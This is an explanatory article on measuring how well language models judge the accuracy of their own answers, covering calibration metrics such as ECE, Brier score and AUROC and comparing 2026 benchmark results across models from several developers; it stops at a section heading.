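# How the accuracy of a language model's self-assessment depends on the model

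## What is self-assessment in a language model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Self-assessment is the model's estimate of how likely one of its answers is to be right. For example, a model might answer that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and, when asked how sure it is, reply "90% sure". The answer is correct, but one answer is not enough to judge whether 90% was an accurate estimate. That requires collecting many of the model's answers and confidence estimates, marking the answers against a key, and comparing the estimates with the results.

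Other software often reads the number. According to *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a system can respond to a low value by passing the question to a stronger model, declining to answer, asking for human review, or using more computation. In practice, the system applies a threshold. The Suez Canal answer, at 90%, would go straight to the user if the threshold were 85% and to a reviewer if it were 95%. This works only if 90% means much the same thing from one answer to the next and keeps that meaning when the operator replaces the model.

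### Stated confidence and token-probability confidence

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalised confidence, is the probability or verbal grade a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The elicitation prompt is the text used to request it, including the scale and the output format, and these prompts vary a good deal. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, and tell the model that 25 means a pure guess among four options. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ask for a probability for every option and rescale the numbers when they do not add up to one. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, instead use seven verbal grades from "very low" to "very high" and space them evenly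 between 0 and 1, so that "somewhat high" counts as 0.67. The researchers chose that spacing, and a different one would give a different calibration result from the same replies.

A stated confidence is a reply to an instruction, so it also depends on the model's instruction-following discipline, meaning how reliably the model does what a prompt asks, including the format and scale of its reply. Some replies contain no usable number. The share that do is called the parse rate, and it differs between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that the probabilities they collected may reflect instruction-following or the framing of the prompt as well as the model's underlying uncertainty.

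Token-probability confidence needs no such question. It comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compute it for an answer of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, x)\right)$$

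which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, gets a confidence of √0.36, or 0.6. The averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. On a multiple-choice question the calculation reduces to the probability of a single letter.

A variant called P(True) combines elements of the two methods. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability of the token for "true". The prompt asks for an assessment, but the result is a token probability rather than a number the model writes.

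Token probabilities have two drawbacks. First, companies that sell access to their models often do not reveal them. Second, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about fact. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the claim itself is hardly in doubt. A false sentence can also have high token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the one before.

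### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model has been trained only to continue text. To get an answer from it, a researcher writes the beginning of a document ("Question: ... Answer:") and lets the model continue. A base model's token probabilities should be accurate because training minimises a penalty whose expected value is smallest when those probabilities equal the true frequencies. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this argument from tokens to meanings. Its theory predicts that base models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answer without written-out reasoning, and in its tests even models with a billion parameters or fewer were.

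An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and converse. Developers usually train it first on example conversations and then on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model receives a reward for the kind of replies people preferred. This favours putting most of the probability on the best-liked reply, regardless of how often answers are actually right or wrong. Chat products use instruction-tuned models and wrap each exchange in a chat template, a fixed layout that distinguishes the user's words from the model's.

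A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A single product can have both reasoning and non-reasoning modes. Tao and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning variants, and the last two are modes of the same released system. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a setting for reasoning effort, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran at three levels. A calibration result for "GPT-5" is therefore incomplete without the setting.

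### Calibration and the overconfidence gap

For $n$ answers from one model, let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a model is perfectly calibrated if

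$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve falls below it.

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

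$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)$$

The gap between a model's mean stated confidence and its accuracy is negative when the model is underconfident. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, a gap of 0.09. The gap is easy to read, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a model gives 100% on half its answers and 60% on the other half, and gets 80% right in both halves, its gap is zero, even though it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second. This matters in practice because the same 11 models were overconfident on difficult logic problems from a law school admission test and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

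Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling, at least between groups of answers. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the example above, the ECE is 0.20. This value depends on how the predictions are binned, which varies between papers. Tao and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin. Studies differ more in which answers they score. Most score only the answer the model chose, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ask for a confidence in all four options of each question,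 three of which are wrong, so their ECE measures a different quantity from the ECE in studies that score only the chosen answer.

### Discrimination and the Brier score

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the level of the numbers. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

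$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Halving every confidence score does not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Ties matter a good deal for stated confidence, since models tend to use only a few round numbers.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

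$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score needs no bins, and it is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use it as their main measure. They compare their models with one that guesses at random among four options and gives 25% confidence each time, which scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of their 15 models had higher scores, meaning they did worse than random guessing.

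### Two models with the same accuracy

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In an invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 95% for each right answer and 85% for each wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.92 |
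| Overconfidence gap | 0 | 0.22 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.21 | 0 |

Model A's answers all fall in a single bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is zero. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Model B's right answers have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1, a distance of 0.05. Its wrong answers have a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0, a distance of 0.85. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. If the bins were twice as wide, all 100 answers would fall into one bin and the ECE would drop to 0.22, with no change in the model. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all of them, so the AUROC is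 1. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.85², or about 0.22.

Model A has a perfect ECE and Model B a poor one, but Model B is more useful for a system that has to decide which answers to accept. Any threshold on Model A's confidence accepts either all 100 answers or none, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A threshold of 90% on Model B's confidence accepts exactly the 70 right answers. The operator has to know to set it there, though, because a threshold of 80% also accepts all 30 wrong ones.

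A recalibration map is a function, fitted on labelled answers, that turns stated confidence into an estimated probability of being right. Guo and colleagues describe several kinds, including histogram binning, which replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of answers in that bin that were right. For Model B, it changes 95% to 100% and 85% to 0%, which reduces both ECE and Brier score to zero. For Model A, it leaves 70% unchanged, and no other function does better, because Model A's stated confidence is always 70% and any function would therefore give all its answers the same probability.

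The form of the map matters as well. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a z + b)}}$$

where $z$, for a stated confidence $c$, can be the log-odds $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. Temperature scaling, in its two-outcome form, keeps only the multiplier $a$. It can stretch or shrink confidence around 50% but cannot carry a value across that point, so it could never bring Model B's 85% below one half. With the offset $b$, Platt scaling comes as close to the right values as one likes. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, reaches them exactly.

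All these methods assume that the answers used for fitting resemble later answers. If the operator applied Model B's fitted step function to Model A, every 70% would become 0%, and the Brier score would rise from 0.21 to 0.70.

The Brier scores of the two models differ by less than 0.01, and an old decomposition explains why. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a review of confidence measures in psychology, set it out as

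$$\text{BS} = O + C - R$$

Here $O$ is accuracy times one minus accuracy, which is 0.21 for both models. $C$ is the calibration error, the mean squared distance between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. $R$, the resolution, is the spread of those accuracies around the overall accuracy. Both $C$ and $R$ are zero for Model A. For Model B, $C$ is 0.2185 and $R$ is 0.21, so they almost cancel. A recalibration map can remove $C$ but cannot create $R$. $O$ also affects comparisons between models. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and always gives 95% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than either model in the table, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

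### Allowing for task performance: meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC also has a weakness when models differ in ability, because errors on an easy task tend to be easier to spot. Psychologists correct for this with a measure from signal detection theory, the statistical theory of telling two kinds of stimulus apart. In a task with two possible responses, d′ measures how well the subject distinguishes the stimuli. It is $z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve; 84% hits and 16% false alarms give a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, and a value of 0.7 means that 70% of the evidence available for the decision was also used in the confidence ratings. Few studies of language models report the M-ratio,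 but *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) calculated it for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, such as judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and found values from about 0.65 to about 0.90. AUROC closely followed d′ (a rank correlation of 0.9), and in one comparison across models and tasks it gave the opposite result to the M-ratio. The method suits two-choice tasks and assumes normally distributed evidence, and psychologists have recently disputed that the M-ratio is fully independent of performance.

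### Early results, 2022 and 2023

Most early expectations about self-assessment came from four papers. The systems they tested are now obsolete, and some of the papers' conclusions have not held for newer models.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They trained it on addition and subtraction, labelling each answer with GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. When tested on questions with several correct answers, the model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.37 for the probability of the answer tokens (lower is better). On multiplication and division, the stated confidence did worse, scoring 0.16 compared with 0.10. The paper showed that a model could learn to express calibrated uncertainty in words, but it also left the impression that this required special training.

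Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, worked mainly with base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the options were lettered, and calibration improved with size. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. An RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening its probabilities with a single temperature setting largely fixed this on three tests. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. These predictions may or may not rely on privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. The paper's main results concern token probabilities and a specially trained output, and include almost nothing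 on numbers that a model writes in its reply, although many readers took the paper to show that large models know what they know, and know it better as they grow.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) turned attention to the confidence that models state. It tested instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2, and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with half the ECE. For GPT-4, the ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024 on trivia questions, but only from 0.445 to 0.350 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each helped further. People concluded that they should just ask models for their confidence, but two details limit that lesson. First, most of the companies did not release token probabilities,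 so the comparison used the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Second, the paper's "AUC" is not AUROC but the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, which rises with accuracy itself.

Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year. Across five models and eight datasets, stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, average ECE improved from 0.52 to 0.18, but average AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63. In one of their tests, GPT-4 behaved like Model A. Prompted to reason step by step, it solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly and gave 100% confidence on every one. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, but its confidence did not distinguish its correct answers from its errors. After this paper, it became common to describe language models as overconfident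 in general.

Later work has qualified both conclusions from 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six newer open models in their ordinary chat form and found a higher ECE for stated percentages than for P(True) in all six. This is the reverse of what "just ask" would suggest, although their test differed in that it scored every option. Models in Michael and colleagues' data are still overconfident on average, but Claude Opus 4.6, which tied for the best Brier score in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' benchmark, was underconfident on all four types of question.

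## How much do leading models differ on the same questions?

In July 2026 ffrench-Constant and colleagues published Brier scores for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 200 multiple-choice questions. The scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, where lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.1875, so the best models' confidence was a good guide to which answers were right, but the worst model's was misleading.

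### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

The questions fall into four groups of 50, each targeting a different kind of mistake. Spatial questions describe a physical scene, such as someone turning over a mug that has a marble inside and a hole in its base. Mathematics questions need several exact steps, so a single rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The last 50 ask about things only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a street kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The first author wrote all 200 by hand and has kept them private so that models can't train on them, which also means outsiders can't check them. Each model answered the full set three times.

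The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the last column of the table gives each model's gain over constant confidence. This gain is $a(1-a)$ minus the model's actual Brier score, where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $a(1-a)$ is the score it would get by giving every answer confidence $a$. The gain equals $R - C$ in the decomposition from the previous section.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Gain over constant confidence |
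|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| *One human volunteer* | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.758 | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.721 | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.705 | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.749 | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
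| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.198 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.012 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.169 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.120 |

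Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best Brier score, but for different reasons. Gemini was right more often and would have scored 0.143 by stating 83% confidence on every question. Its actual stated confidence improved on that score by 0.040, about half the gain of Claude Opus 4.6 and about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.5, which ranks ninth by Brier score. GPT-5 Nano rises from sixth by Brier score to second when models are ranked by this gain, but its result is harder to interpret because it gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, and the scoring rule treats such replies as 25% guesses.

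Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked last and would have done much better by saying 55% every time. Nearly all its replies were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found little relation between its stated confidence and whether it was right. It was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions. The strongest models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually gave 25% but were right far more than a quarter of the time, presumably because they could often tell which option was more likely.

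Within families, the larger model usually had the lower Brier score, as in each pair of Claude Opus and Sonnet models and both generations of Gemini. Much of the difference comes from accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.042, about three quarters of which comes from getting more answers right. GPT-5 Mini and Nano both scored better than the full GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, so the paper's claim that the larger model wins in every family needs a qualification. Raising the effort from low to standard improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 to 0.117 with little change in accuracy. Raising it to high brought no further improvement.

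The change from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is the clearest case of self-assessment improving without much more knowledge. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points, while the ECE halved and the gain over constant confidence nearly doubled.

Small differences in the table mean little. The standard deviation of the Brier score over the three runs was 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.012 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it reached 0.021 for GPT-5 Nano. These figures cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. A different set of 200 questions could reorder models with similar scores, though probably not those at the top and bottom. The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. This person had the lowest ECE and the largest gain in the table, but one volunteer is too few to tell whether people in general would do as well.

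### Twenty models on a keep-or-withdraw test

Clinical psychologists check that a person has answered a personality questionnaire properly before they interpret the result, because someone who ticks "true" for every item still gets a meaningless score. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) applied the same kind of check to 20 language models, testing whether their confidence contained any information about individual answers.

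The models answered a set of 524 questions described in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026). The questions cover six kinds of task, such as generalising from made-up words, working out what a speaker implied, and deciding whether 0.000999 is larger than 0.00100. After each answer, the model chose whether to KEEP or WITHDRAW it and whether to BET or NOT BET that it was right. The models were not asked for probabilities, so the study has no ECE or Brier score to compare with those from ConfidenceBench.

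Cacioli calculated six indices from these choices, with names borrowed from clinical questionnaires. Four have fixed thresholds, and a model that crosses any of these is classed as invalid, meaning its confidence data should not be interpreted.

| Index | Definition | Invalid if |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model keeps | 95% or more |
| F | Share of answers it withdraws on questions where at least 85% of models kept theirs | 50% or more |
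| Fp | Share of right answers that it withdraws | 50% or more |
| RBS | Withdrawal rate on right answers minus withdrawal rate on wrong answers | above 0 |

The other two are K, the share of wrong answers the model bets on, and TRIN, the share of its replies that match its more common choice, whether that is keeping or withdrawing.

Four models crossed at least one threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, withdrew 94.6% of its right answers, though it still bet that many of them were right. Its closest non-reasoning relative, DeepSeek-V3.2, withdrew 8.6%. Qwen 80B Think, also a reasoning model, kept 97.4% of its wrong answers, compared with 78.2% for its closest non-reasoning relative, Qwen 80B Instruct. Gemma 1B, a very small model from Google, withdrew right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed two thresholds. It kept 96.7% of its wrong answers, and its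 withdrawal rate was about one percentage point higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

Cacioli then tested the classification against the correlation between keeping an answer and being right, which had not been used to classify the models. For the 16 models that passed, the average correlation was 0.18, and it was significantly positive for 14 of them. For the four that failed, it was −0.80 (DeepSeek-R1), −0.03 (Gemma 1B), −0.001 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.05 (Qwen 80B Think). The two groups clearly differ, but passing the screen does not mean that a model judges its answers well, because a correlation of 0.18 corresponds to only about 3% of the variation in correctness.

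The thresholds themselves are less secure. They have so far been applied only to the 20 models on which Cacioli developed them, with each question asked once. The RBS threshold makes no allowance for chance, so a model whose withdrawals are unrelated to its errors could fall on either side of it. In a simulation in the paper, a policy of keeping 80% of answers at random passed the screen. DeepSeek-R1's inverted pattern is far too strong to be due to chance, but the gaps between wrong and right answers for Gemma 1B (−2.8 points) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−1.0 points) may well be.

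### Why the tests disagree about Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore ties for the best score in one study but has an uninformative signal in the other. Accuracy explains part of the conflict. Five models appear in both studies: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both Claude models rank above all three Gemini models on ConfidenceBench when the ranking uses gain over constant confidence instead of Brier score. Both Claude models also withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in Cacioli's data, while the Gemini models kept almost everything. The studies still differ on which Claude model is better, since Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of all the models on the keep-or-withdraw test.

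Part of the conflict remains, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's percentages on ConfidenceBench were related to correctness, while its decisions to keep or withdraw answers seem not to have been. A gain of 0.040 is hard to get from confidence that has no relation to correctness.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have made too few errors for the keep-or-withdraw test to work. On the four tasks that Cacioli scored by plain accuracy, its results imply about 17 wrong answers out of 362. Across the five tasks with the same two follow-up questions, it kept 97.1% of its 452 answers and so withdrew about 13. If 30 of the 452 answers were wrong and it withdrew one of those 30, it would have kept 96.7% of its wrong answers, which matches the published figure, and the correlation between keeping an answer and being right would be close to zero. If four of the 13 withdrawn answers had been wrong, the correlation would have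 been about 0.17, nearly the average of the models that passed, so the verdict on this model may depend on about three answers.

The form of the question could also matter. A model that is 70% sure of one answer and 99% sure of another has good reason to keep both, especially since the sample questions mention no penalty for keeping a wrong answer. A scale from 0 to 100 would show the difference. Cacioli has some evidence that the form of the question changes the result. In one of the six tasks, the model had to decide before answering whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. Twelve of the 20 models had a different validity profile on that task than when they judged an answer they had already given. Several models that withdrew a fair number of wrong answers after giving them always chose to answer directly when they had to decide beforehand. But neither research team gave the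 same model both a percentage scale and a keep-or-withdraw choice on the same questions, so this explanation is untested for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The mix of questions probably favours the model on ConfidenceBench, where a quarter of the questions are obviously unanswerable. Suppose a model gave 25% confidence on all of those and got 40% right, and gave 97% confidence on everything else and got 97% right. Its accuracy would be 83% and its Brier score about 0.09, even if it could not pick out a single error within either group. It would only need to recognise the type of question. That skill would help much less on Cacioli's set, which has just eight questions about the limits of the model's knowledge. Recalculating the gain without the unanswerable questions would test this directly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues chart accuracy and Brier score by question type for selected models, but their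 overall ranking pools all four types.

A third test suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro does not treat all of its answers as correct. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, this rate was 38 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The predecessor's rate cannot have been above 100%, so the newer model's was at most 62%, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least 38% of the questions it did not get right. This fits poorly with a model that keeps 96.7% of its wrong answers. That figure is therefore more likely to reflect which questions were used and how the choice was presented than a complete lack of self-assessment, though the evidence does not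 show how much each contributes.

### Famous subjects and known facts

Recognising a type of question can be subtler, as when a model is more confident about a famous person than an obscure one, whether or not it knows the particular fact. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested for this in May 2026 with 200 factual questions. Half concerned the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views in a larger collection, and half those with the fewest. The models saw a document with a wrong answer, reasoned about the question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study compared these ratings with the subject's fame and with whether the model had answered correctly in earlier tests without the misleading document.

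| Model | Correlation of confidence with fame | Correlation of confidence with knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Confidence followed fame more closely than knowledge for Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini, and followed both about equally for Claude and DeepSeek. Variants of Claude and Gemini with long reasoning switched on gave similar results to the ordinary versions in the table.

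A subject's fame is a reasonable clue to whether a model knows the answer, because models know more about famous subjects, but it doesn't help when the subjects are all about equally obscure. Among the 100 obscure questions, confidence had no relation to page views, and its correlation with knowing the fact was 0.13, or about 2% of the variation. Models had only a very weak sense of which obscure facts they knew. A model's confidence may therefore separate right from wrong answers well when an operator tests it on a mixture of famous and obscure subjects, but far less well on a specialised set of questions.

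The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. The study used one type of correlation for fame and another for knowledge, and Jeripity Venkata gives no margin of error for the difference between the two correlations. The five-point scale was also too coarse for some models. Gemini gave the top rating 91% of the time, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its result doesn't describe current leading models. Every rating also followed a misleading document, so it may reflect the model's reaction to the document as well as its knowledge.

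Despite its apparent advantage, Claude often followed the document and rated its confidence high even when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Across all conditions combined, its confidence had almost no correlation with whether it resisted the wrong answer, whereas the other models' confidence did correlate with it. Jeripity Venkata concludes that Claude's ratings partly followed the framing of the instructions.

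### An audit on two large benchmarks

ConfidenceBench has few questions, and its author wrote them to be awkward. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, October 2026) reports models' stated confidence on two much larger public tests. The researchers used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which has exam-style questions with up to ten options, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images. Eight models completed the image test, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, two smaller GPT-5.4 models and open models from Alibaba and Meta. The prompt asked for an answer, a justification of at most 30 words and a probability from 1 to 100.

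All eight models were overconfident on the image questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.108. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points. Accuracy on this test ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%, so the model with that gap must have been right at most about 40% of the time, with an average confidence of at least about 87%. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 was again the best calibrated, and several others were strongly overconfident.

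These results differ from those of ConfidenceBench, where the best models tended to be underconfident on some kinds of question. The two studies tested different models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the questions. The limit on reply length may also have contributed. Commercial models could use at most 320 tokens and open models 220, which leaves little room to work out an answer and can reduce a model's accuracy without lowering its stated confidence. The study did not vary the limit, so it did not measure this effect.

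A model's stated confidence can be useful even when it is too high. Choi and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy by having people check only some of its answers. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. GPT-5.5 got 80.5% of MMLU-Pro right, and with 200 checked answers the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 under the standard formula for a simple random sample of the same size. The improvement implies that GPT-5.5's confidence accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in whether its answers were right. The procedure uses confidence only to sort the answers, so it works even if answers given with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Taking equal numbers from every group would have raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers had similar confidence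 and the small groups would have used up too many of the checks.

### How often the newest models guess

The developers have since released stronger models, and for several of these the available figures concern guessing instead of stated confidence. They come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It has 3,000 questions without answer options, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and a model may say that it does not know. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

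$$H = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The rate ranges from zero, for a model that declines whenever it would be wrong, to near 100%, for one that always guesses. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a much higher guessing rate. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, out of the 32% it did not get right, which is a guessing rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Together with its guessing rate of 11%, that implies about 59% right answers and only 5% wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.1 gave more than four times as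 many wrong answers.

OpenAI's models also changed a lot within one generation. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. These figures are not directly comparable with the November rates because they come from an older set of questions, before version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy.

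The guessing rate measures a model's decisions to abstain, not its stated confidence. Suppose that two models have the same estimate of their chance of being right on every question. If one answers whenever the chance is above 20% and the other only when it is above 80%, their guessing rates will differ widely even though their self-assessments are equally accurate. Like Cacioli's index L, the share of wrong answers that a model keeps, the guessing rate does not count the right answers that a cautious model withholds. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% is therefore not evidence that its answers are right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

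A model also does not need much knowledge to have a low guessing rate. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Accuracy therefore has to be read alongside the guessing rate, and the firm's overall index includes the two as separate components and gives accuracy twice the weight.

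## Do larger, newer and reasoning models judge themselves better?

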